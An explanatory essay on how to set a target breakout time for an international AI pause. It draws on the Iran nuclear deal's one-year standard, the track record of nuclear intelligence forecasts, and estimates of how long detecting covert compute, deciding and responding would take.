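# Choosing a target breakout time for an AI pause when estimates are uncertain

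## What breakout time means and how it sets the limit for a pause

An AI pause is an enforced agreement to stop the development of artificial intelligence at a set limit. A common aim is to stop before recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems with little or no human help. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic warned that AI could reach this stage within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause work on their most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

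Any such agreement has to state what it still permits. It should forbid some harmless models as well as dangerous ones, because developers could get from some harmless models to a dangerous one too quickly. Researchers already use AI models to tune new systems, improve training methods and try out ideas, so each generation speeds up work on the next. A team that starts 80% of the way to dangerous AI will probably cover the last 20% faster than earlier teams covered the 20% before it. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward dangerous AI. If the agreement permits models up to the 80% mark, a cheater may build dangerous AI before anyone notices.

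Breakout time measures how close permitted AI is to dangerous AI. It is the time a capable violator needs to get from one to the other, counted from the start of the violation.

### A violation on a timeline

Suppose a pause is in force. The permitted frontier is the most capable AI that the pause allows anyone to have. A government or company starts a covert project, a secret AI programme that breaches the pause, and tries to build more capable AI, starting from the permitted frontier. Events might run as follows.

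| Months since the violation began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The violator starts work from the permitted frontier |
| 5 | Inspectors or intelligence services detect the project |
| 8 | Governments decide what to do about it |
| 12 | An effective response is in place |
| 36 | The violator reaches dangerous AI, if the designers of the pause estimated correctly |

The detection and decision dates are invented for illustration. The 12-month and 36-month figures come from a September 2026 proposal, described below.

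The first twelve months are the reaction time, which runs from the start of the violation until a response takes effect. Reaction time sets the floor, the shortest true breakout time that the parties can tolerate, because a violator who needs less time than that will break out before the response takes effect. The 36 months are the target breakout time, the estimate that the designers aim for when they set the limits. It is a median, meaning that they think the true breakout time is as likely to be longer as shorter. The margin is the difference between the target and the floor, here 24 months.

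Nobody knows the true breakout time in advance, which is why there is a margin. If it is 30 months, the response arrives a year and a half early, but if it is only four months, the violator has dangerous AI before the inspectors have found the project.

### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest limit is a freeze at today's frontier. Each company might stay at its own current level, or those behind might catch up with the leader and then stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a similar idea, in which one leading laboratory stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and resumes if the others do not follow. This is one company's promise rather than an enforced agreement, but it sets the limit at the same level. Irving stresses a practical advantage of this approach, which is that a company can define the stop in terms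 of its existing teams and projects.

A freeze preserves whatever breakout time exists on the day it begins, and that may be too little. The September 2026 proposal put full recursive self-improvement one to two years away at the current rate of progress. Two months later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) forecast that AI would automate much of AI research during 2027, and placed the median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, perhaps in early 2028. Both forecasts are for the whole industry working at full speed. A covert project with a small share of the chips would move more slowly, but a state that openly left the agreement and kept its data centres might not. So neither forecast is an estimate of breakout time, but together they make it hard to assume that a freeze in late 2026 would leave a breakout time of two or three years.

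A second kind of limit bans AI above a set level of capability. Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises it, the United States and China would bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, raise a shared ceiling on capability together, and pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human geniuses.

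Plan A is as much about pacing as pausing, because the ceiling moves for years before it stops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A pause in the strict sense holds that level fixed.

A ban on dangerous capabilities targets what people fear, but it leaves almost no breakout time if it permits every capability just short of dangerous. A developer may also discover that a model is dangerous only after training it.

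A third approach caps computing power, which is easier to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10^22. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored sites, and it would restrict research into better algorithms.

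The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues argue that a strict cap is justified because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous AI, and setting the threshold too high would do enormous harm. But they concede that a limit on computation doesn't specify a breakout time. Their agreement lets existing chips keep running, and they worry that this makes "breakout time too short", whereas a country that had to rebuild a dismantled chip industry might need a decade or more. They accept the risk to keep today's AI in use, and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

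In the fourth approach, the parties first agree on the minimum time a violator should need to break out, then choose permitted models, chip limits and research rules that produce that delay. Inspectors cannot measure breakout time directly, so the agreement would still have to set limits on capabilities and chip counts. Breakout time is therefore mainly a way to choose the numbers for the other three limits.

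Setting the limit by breakout time also lets the parties trade one restriction against another. In the September 2026 proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and lets each holder have N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that stops at Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0 and allows 2N chips. The figures are a guess, but the principle holds generally, because breakout time depends on chips, methods and people as well as the model.

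For the same reason, two breakout times are comparable only if they assume the same violator and the same endpoint. Plan A calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten. But it assumes that the violator has hidden only 1.5% of existing computing power, and it measures the time until an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI-driven improvement) gives the violator a decisive strategic advantage. The September proposal assumes a skilled team with ample resources and uses an earlier endpoint. A decade under Plan A's definition could therefore be consistent with two or three years under the September proposal's.

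Plan A and the MIRI agreement are still options for what should follow an emergency stop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard for a deal similar to one of the two.

### The proposal of September 2026

The multi-year target comes from an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and its risks. Its author wrote it quickly, to publish it well before a meeting of the American and Chinese presidents planned for late September, and admitted that parts of it were underspecified. The target was modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb.

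Two developments count as dangerous under the proposal. One is full recursive self-improvement, with no human needed in the loop. The other is the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, for instance by helping someone create and release a new deadly virus. A biological attack is a catastrophe in itself, while recursive self-improvement is dangerous because of what it leads to. According to Scher and colleagues, AI that automates its own development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware, and it might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.

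A violator may need fewer chips, or less time, to get help with a virus than to automate AI research. To guarantee a minimum breakout time, designers therefore need to estimate the breakout time for each of the two dangers and base the limit on the shorter estimate.

The author asks for a target breakout time of two to three years "at bare minimum", to be confident that the true breakout time will be at least one year and that "somewhat sluggish human institutions" will have time to react. AI progress is hard to predict because it is self-reinforcing, so the estimate will have wide error bars and the designers must aim well above the one year they need. The author would rather aim for three years and risk getting only one than aim for one year and get four months, even if the higher target means deleting some existing models.

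In both cases the true breakout time is a third of the estimate, so the author is not assuming that people estimate long times more accurately than short ones. With a three-year target, the response arrives just in time despite this error, but with a one-year target it arrives eight months late.

Dividing an estimate by its error factor gives a pessimistic value, here the 5th percentile, which the true figure has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below. A three-year target gives at least a 95% chance that the true breakout time is above one year if the error factor is three or less. For a two-year target, the error factor must be two or less. The range of two to three years therefore depends on a judgement about how wrong the estimate can be, which the essay neither states nor supports with a calculation.

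The limit and the other rules of the pause are also meant to change as needed to keep breakout time from falling below a fixed target. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body in charge of the pause could lower the permitted frontier by a model generation. If someone publicly released the trained parameters of a model above the limit, nobody could recall it, but the same body could cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

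### The premises behind the target

The argument rests on three claims: institutions react slowly, estimates of breakout time are very uncertain, and a target that is too short does far more harm than one that is too long. Each claim needs separate testing because evidence for one does little to support the others.

The claim about institutions sets the minimum at one year. The author calls this figure somewhat arbitrary and defends it mainly by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. That is thin support for a number on which the target depends so heavily. With an error factor of three, a reaction time of six months would call for a target of eighteen months, and a reaction time of two years would call for six years.

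The uncertainty in the estimates determines how many times longer than the floor the target must be. The reason given for expecting worse estimates than in the nuclear case is that partly developed AI helps to build the rest, whereas each pound of uranium takes about as much work to enrich as the last, and a half-finished stock does nothing to speed up the remainder. This is a good reason to expect worse estimates, but it doesn't establish how much worse. If forecasters could bring the error factor down to 1.5, a target of eighteen months would protect a one-year floor. If the factor were ten, even a three-year target would leave less than four months in the pessimistic case.

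A margin is justified only because a limit that is too loose would do more harm than one that is too strict. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the designers could aim for a breakout time of exactly one year and accept an even chance of falling short. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, makes the more general claim that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks that a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, so most of the harm from excessive caution would be delay.

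wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, denies exactly this. Current progress depends on a flood of investment, the argument runs, and once a pause breaks the momentum it will be hard to restart; a pause probably means an AI winter, a long collapse of funding and interest. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human survival. If that is right, erring long could also bring a permanent loss, and the premise no longer holds as a matter of course. But wolajacy's objection is to pausing at all. It tells against a three-year target in particular only if a lower limit makes the winter more likely than a higher one would, perhaps because investors who might sit out a freeze would not return after governments had ordered the deletion of the best models.

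## The one-year breakout standard in the Iran nuclear deal

The idea of setting limits by breakout time comes from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed to in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Breakout time has a narrower meaning in nuclear policy than in the AI proposal. It is the time a country would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb, excluding the time to build the bomb itself.

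### How to calculate a nuclear breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in centrifuges that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), a breakout estimate depends on how much material one bomb takes, how many centrifuges the country has and how good they are, and how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level. Analysts usually assume that one bomb takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

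Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, using a standard formula:

Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are their shares of uranium-235. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium at 90% takes about 4,800 units if the feed is natural uranium and 0.3% is left in the waste. It takes about 1,160 units if the feed is reactor fuel at 3.67% and 1% is left in the waste because feed is plentiful. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done about three-quarters of the work.

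The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and keep 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67%. If an IR-1 does about 0.8 units of enrichment work a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,050. The permitted stock would supply six or seven of the 25 kilograms with relatively little work, and the rest would have to come from natural uranium, so producing all 25 takes about 3,900 units. Dividing 3,900 by 4,050 gives 0.96 years, or about eleven and a half months.

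The same arithmetic shows why the negotiators needed both limits. Before the deal, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held roughly 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

| Centrifuges in use | With about 10,000 kg in stock | With 300 kg in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 2 months | about 6 months |
| 5,060 | about 3½ months | about 11½ months |

These figures ignore the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges and replace broken ones, so the actual breakout times would be somewhat longer. The figures are still close to the official estimates, which the Arms Control Association reports as two to three months for the period before the 2013 interim agreement and about twelve months under the deal.

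### What the limits were and what the year was for

Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, and to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. Those limits ran for ten years. It also agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

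The negotiators derived these numbers from the one-year target. A State Department official later described breakout as "a useful analytic framework" for negotiating the technical limits on enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The concept also helped to sell the deal. Secretary of State John Kerry repeatedly promised to extend breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", as FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) recounts.

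Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the year should give governments enough time "to generate an international response" (quoted in the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service report). In more detail, the plan was to detect the violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, bomb the facilities before Iran had enough material for a weapon.

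It is harder to find out why the negotiators chose twelve months rather than nine or eighteen. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, traced the figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as Obama's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Samore called a year's notice "more than enough time to destroy the facility" and a compromise that the White House would accept. Within a year, the one-year standard had become official policy. Chin and Lincy found the rationale unclear and objected that the standard relied in practice on military force, because sanctions take longer than a year to work.

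The Iran deal shows that governments can use a target breakout time as a basis for negotiation. But the one-year figure was partly a bargaining position, so it lends little support to the one-year minimum in the AI proposal.

### An older rule that ties inspection to speed

The IAEA had linked the timing of inspections to the speed of a violation long before 2015. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives a conversion time for each kind of nuclear material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The glossary also gives a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

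| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. According to the IAEA text quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they assume that the state already has all the secret facilities it needs, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under those assumptions, detection time should roughly match conversion time, according to the same text.

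For the most dangerous materials, the goals fall short of this principle. A state that diverted highly enriched metal could finish making weapon parts in ten days, while the inspectors' goal allows them a month to detect the diversion. Even if the two times matched, inspectors would detect the diversion only as the state finished. The 2015 deal was more ambitious because its one-year breakout time had to cover the response as well as the detection.

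### Criticisms of the measure

Many critics pointed out that after producing enough uranium gas for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, an explainer on breakout calculations, puts these steps at several months or longer. Leaked reports of an Israeli assessment from June 2020 put Iran six months from having enough material and about two years from having a bomb. Iran would also be unlikely to risk war for a single untested weapon, and producing material for several would take longer. On this view, breakout time makes the danger look closer than it is and may encourage a premature attack.

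The reply is that Iran could do much of the weapon work while the centrifuges were running. When the talks ended, US intelligence thought the weapon work would take about a year and could overlap with enrichment, so the total would still be about a year. Weapon work is also easier to hide than enrichment, which is the last stage that inspectors can follow reliably. That is a good reason to measure breakout time only to the end of enrichment, even if the danger comes later.

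A second, more damaging objection is that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitored, whereas US intelligence judged that it would more likely use secret ones. Defenders of the deal answered that other provisions covered the secret route, since inspectors could visit undeclared sites and monitored the uranium supply and the stored centrifuges. IAEA and US officials said they were confident of detecting a secret attempt. This is a fair defence of the deal, but it means the one-year figure described only part of the protection. A violator with a hidden plant and a hidden stock would have had a different breakout time, which nobody could calculate.

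Analysts who changed the assumptions also got very different answers. Shortly before the final deal, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw* (2015) that Iran's breakout time would be about three months, mainly because Iran would restart roughly 14,000 stored centrifuges. The simplified calculation gives the same figure, with some 19,000 machines performing 3,900 units in about three months, but only if they all run from the first day. Reinstalling thousands of centrifuges takes time, and removing them from monitored storage would have alerted the IAEA at once.

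Such disagreements about what a violator would do changed the estimate by a factor of four. Uncertainty about the centrifuges mattered less, because inspectors had reported on the IR-1 for more than a decade and the United States reportedly kept some of its own to test its assumptions.

### The estimates after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence still estimated its breakout time at about twelve months. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, notifying the IAEA in advance, and estimates of its breakout time fell.

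American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 badly damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be working. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters on intelligence estimates from before and after the strikes. The estimates cover the time needed to build a finished weapon, so they are not comparable with the figures given earlier.

| Date of estimate | Time needed | Endpoint | Reported by |
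|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim agreement | 2–3 months | material for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019 | about 12 months | material for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | material for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | material for one bomb | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | material for one bomb | Congressional Research Service |
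| Just before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | finished weapon | Slattery and colleagues |
| After the strikes, unchanged in May 2026 | 9–12 months | finished weapon | Slattery and colleagues |

In the spring of 2025, Iran was less than a week from breakout by one definition and three to six months from a bomb by the other. A breakout time quoted without its endpoint can therefore be misread by a factor of ten or more.

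In 2022 State Department officials said that if Iran returned to all the deal's old limits, its breakout time would still be less than a year, because it had since learned to run better centrifuges.

The estimates have become much less certain since the strikes. Before the strikes, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran could turn this stock into material for nine or ten weapons within weeks. Iran would need working centrifuges to do so, and US and Iranian officials both say that it has not resumed enrichment. A second round of strikes began in February 2026. According to Slattery and colleagues, it did not change the intelligence estimate, partly because Iran still had its uranium.

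Nobody outside Iran can verify its current breakout time. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 attacks, and a year later it described itself in a confidential report as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service called the current breakout timeline unclear. In mid-November Iran announced that it would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently, as Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. There was no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move toward a weapon, but the inspectors could not establish where its uranium was.

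### How well nuclear forecasts have done

Iran never tried to break out, so nobody knows whether the one-year estimate was right. For other nuclear programmes, the outcome is known, and forecasters greatly overestimated some programmes and greatly underestimated others.

The best-known underestimate concerns the Soviet Union. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. They tested one on 29 August 1949, about fourteen months after the forecast. The CIA's central estimate of about five years was more than four times the actual time. Even the earliest date, which should have served as the safe assumption, was ten months too late. A CIA memorandum repeated both dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

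Iraq is a less certain case. Dick Cheney, who was defence secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, recalled in 2002 that analysts had put Saddam Hussein five to ten years from a bomb, but that after the war they found he had been perhaps one year away. Cheney was then arguing for a new invasion over a weapons programme that no longer existed, and the one-year figure is an estimate because the war stopped the work. But inspectors did find a large secret effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method that Western intelligence had not expected. They also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding.

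Many other programmes have been slower than people feared. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that launched nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their own scientists. *Misestimation* (2014), a review of the US intelligence record by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, found both overestimates and underestimates of nuclear programmes.

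Iran still had no bomb in 2026, despite a long series of warnings. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of the Israeli parliament, said Iran would be able to make a bomb within three to five years. In 1993 the director of the CIA estimated eight to ten years. In February 2009 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, announced that Iran had reached "nuclear weapons breakout capability", according to a CNN chronology on KTVZ.

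Some of these examples do not count against the forecasters, because being able to build a bomb is different from deciding to build one. In 2007 US intelligence judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By 2013 Iran could have made that much in two to three months, so the forecast was about right, but Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association makes the same point about 2019 and 2020, when breakout time fell by half or more without any sign that Iran had decided to build one.

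Delays caused by hesitation in the slow programmes are little use for estimating breakout time, because a breakout estimate assumes a violator who has already decided to go ahead and who works competently. Bad management, which Hymans emphasises, is more relevant, since a secret project may well suffer from it. But a government cannot count on its adversary being badly run, so the Soviet and Iraqi cases deserve more weight than their small number would suggest when setting a minimum breakout time.

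### What carries over to AI

The designers of an AI pause could choose a minimum breakout time and derive limits from it, as the Iran negotiators did for centrifuges and enriched uranium stocks. They could also measure breakout time only up to the last stage that inspectors can observe, and write separate rules for secret projects instead of relying on one number for both known and secret projects. After 2025, they would also have good reason to protect inspections, because without inspectors the breakout time of even a known programme became guesswork.

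The breakout calculation for uranium cannot be applied to AI. Enrichment is roughly linear, so doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time. Purity can be a misleading measure of progress, because reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching 90%, but physicists can calculate exactly how quickly the rest will go and allow for it. AI progress speeds up further progress, and there is no equivalent of the separative work unit for calculating by how much.

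The starting positions differ too. Iran had no bomb in 2015, and inspectors knew where its declared centrifuges were, whereas large numbers of AI chips already exist with little monitoring. Uranium is also hard to replace once a country has shipped it abroad or diluted it, but anyone who gives up a trained model and keeps a copy still has the full model.

The negotiators in 2015 could aim for a breakout time of one year without adding a safety margin, because they knew how many centrifuges Iran had and how fast they worked. The CIA had neither kind of information in 1948. An AI estimate today would rest on more information than the CIA had, but less than the negotiators had. The CIA's failure is only one case, so it can't establish how large an error to expect. But if the designers of a pause were off by the same factor as the CIA, a three-year target would leave a true breakout time of a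 little over eight months.

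## How much time detection, decision and response take

The floor equals the reaction time, so it depends on how fast institutions work. Reaction time has three parts:

Reaction time = time to detect the violation + time to decide on a response + time to carry it out

Slow detection leaves less time for decision and response, because the violator makes progress before anyone notices. If the true breakout time is twelve months and inspectors find the project after eight, governments have four months left to decide and respond. The September 2026 proposal, *AI breakout time*, allows one year for all three parts together and does not divide it among them.

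### Detecting a violation

Monitoring may deter secret projects, as it does in the model of a two-country pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), but the floor on breakout time has to cover cases where deterrence fails.

How easily inspectors can find an undeclared computing site depends mostly on its size, and smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, can mostly be detected, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. It cites an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. If owners actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales and company records help to some extent. The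 research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

A breach of a research ban may not involve a large site. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. Secret data centres are the hardest problem on the list. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes many more chips, so it is easier to detect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less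 sure about human sources. They consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the quickest methods to set up, but describe all three as having "unclear effectiveness". A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long detection would take, and neither does Scher. The IAEA has goals for how quickly it should detect missing nuclear material, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

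The closest thing to an estimate of detection time comes from Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. It studies how American inspectors could use electricity data to look for unregistered AI chips. Parshall's goal is a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a covert training run within two years. Inspectors would use electricity data to rule out most buildings, then visit a random sample of the rest. For a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, they would need roughly 2,600 to 6,700 visits a year, depending on where the sites are. For a run of 10^25 operations, they would need about 24,000 to 40,000. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the first programme looks practical and the second would be difficult.

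Parshall derives the two-year goal from the economics of training and not from the time governments need to act. Because hardware and methods keep improving, a very long run loses out to one that starts later with better tools. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that under a strict pause these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year:

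g = ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03 ≈ 0.49, so 1/g ≈ 2 years

At today's growth rates the answer would be about four and a half months.

A two-year deadline for discovery is twice as long as the September proposal allows for the entire reaction, although most discoveries would come sooner. If inspectors pick sites at random and work at a steady pace, a 95% chance of discovery within two years implies an average of about eight months to the first discovery and a 22% chance of none in the first year.

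Those figures are optimistic because they assume that inspectors who visit the right building always find the chips, and that the electricity data are trustworthy. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but a government that ran the covert project itself would control the data and the inspectors. Foreign inspectors could not make up for this under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which limits challenge inspections (those that follow up a specific suspicion) to 20 a year in any one country.

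### Waiting for a decision

The September proposal's main reason for a one-year floor is that top-level meetings happen once a year. If evidence of a violation arrives at a random point between meetings, the wait for the next one averages six months and can reach twelve.

Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes four months and carrying out a response takes three. The table gives the resulting reaction times for different meeting schedules.

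| Decision-makers meet | Average wait | Longest wait | Average reaction time | Longest reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once a year | 6 months | 12 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| twice a year | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| every quarter | 1½ months | 3 months | 8½ months | 10 months |
| every month | ½ month | 1 month | 7½ months | 8 months |

A one-year floor is too short if meetings are held only once a year. The response would be late whenever the wait for a meeting was longer than five months, which would happen in seven cases out of twelve. The argument from annual meetings therefore supports a floor of nineteen months, rather than the one year it is meant to justify. With quarterly meetings, a one-year floor leaves two months to spare.

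The result is sensitive to the four-month figure for detection. If detection took eight months on average, as Parshall's inspection rate implies, the average reaction time with quarterly meetings would be twelve and a half months, slightly over the floor.

The UN Security Council can meet at any time and presidents can call each other, so few governments would wait for an annual summit after learning of a dangerous violation. An annual or slower cycle is more realistic for revising the rules of a pause. The MIRI draft, for instance, schedules a general review of the treaty every three years but handles suspected violations through a separate procedure.

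But the table also assumes, optimistically, that the first meeting settles the matter. With annual meetings, a single postponement would raise the longest reaction time from 19 months to 31. The IAEA's governing board meets about five times a year, yet it did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until three years and some fifteen regular meetings after the first public disclosures about the country's secret nuclear sites. The members had to establish the facts and then agree on what to do about them, and meeting more often would not have helped much with either.

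### How long past responses took

Three cases from the nuclear age give an idea of the range.

| Case | Start to discovery | Discovery to decision | Decision to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | about 3 months | 6 days, to a naval blockade | 6 days, to a Soviet promise to withdraw |
| Syria's secret reactor, 2001–2007 | about 6 years | about 6 months, to an Israeli air strike | one night |
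| Iran's undeclared nuclear work, 1991–2013 | about 11 years | 4 years and 4 months, to the first UN sanctions | 7 years, to an interim agreement |

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment for much of 2003 to 2005, so some of the delay reflects a response that was partly working. Still, a violator with a breakout time of one year, or even three, would have finished before the sanctions began.

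The negotiators of the 2015 deal tried to prevent a repetition by writing deadlines into the text. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. A complaint about a serious breach went to a joint commission for 15 days and to foreign ministers for another 15, followed by five days for a last attempt at agreement. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days (the "snapback") unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions. On paper, the process took 65 days from complaint to sanctions.

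In practice it took more than six years. Iran first exceeded the limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute process in January 2020, then left it unresolved while they looked for a diplomatic solution. They triggered the snapback only on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. Sanctions returned 30 days later, as the procedure intended. Most of the delay came before the trigger, because the three governments had reasons to wait and nothing in the text required them to start.

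The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that governments can move much faster. President Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites on the morning of 16 October 1962, met with about fifteen advisers before noon, and announced a blockade six days later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Those thirteen days don't include the time before discovery. Soviet ships had begun carrying the forces to Cuba in July, so the time from the first shipments to Khrushchev's agreement was about three and a half months, still well inside a one-year floor.

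This speed was possible because the photographs were clear, a single government could decide, and it had overwhelming naval power close to the site. A photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, so evidence of an AI violation would probably be easier to dispute. Speed was also dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. A longer breakout time would let governments try less risky responses first.

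Israel obtained photographs of the Syrian reactor in the spring of 2007 and bombed it that September. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. As in the earlier cases, a single government with good evidence and the means to use force acted within weeks or months, while an international body took years.

The time to carry out a response varies just as much. The illustrative three months is plausible for a military strike or for switching off a known data centre, but much too short for sanctions, which took years to bring Iran to an agreement. The September proposal says that a pause must allow for the use of force against especially harmful violators, but leaves out the details. Its one-year minimum therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the kind of response.

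### Notice before leaving

A state might also leave the agreement openly, in which case the other parties wouldn't need to detect anything. If the treaty requires notice, they can start reacting before the state is free to build, so they have the notice period plus the breakout time.

Scher and colleagues propose that a state give twelve months' notice before withdrawing from an AI treaty. They want a long period because the state would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, under the other members' supervision. The Outer Space Treaty also requires twelve months' notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

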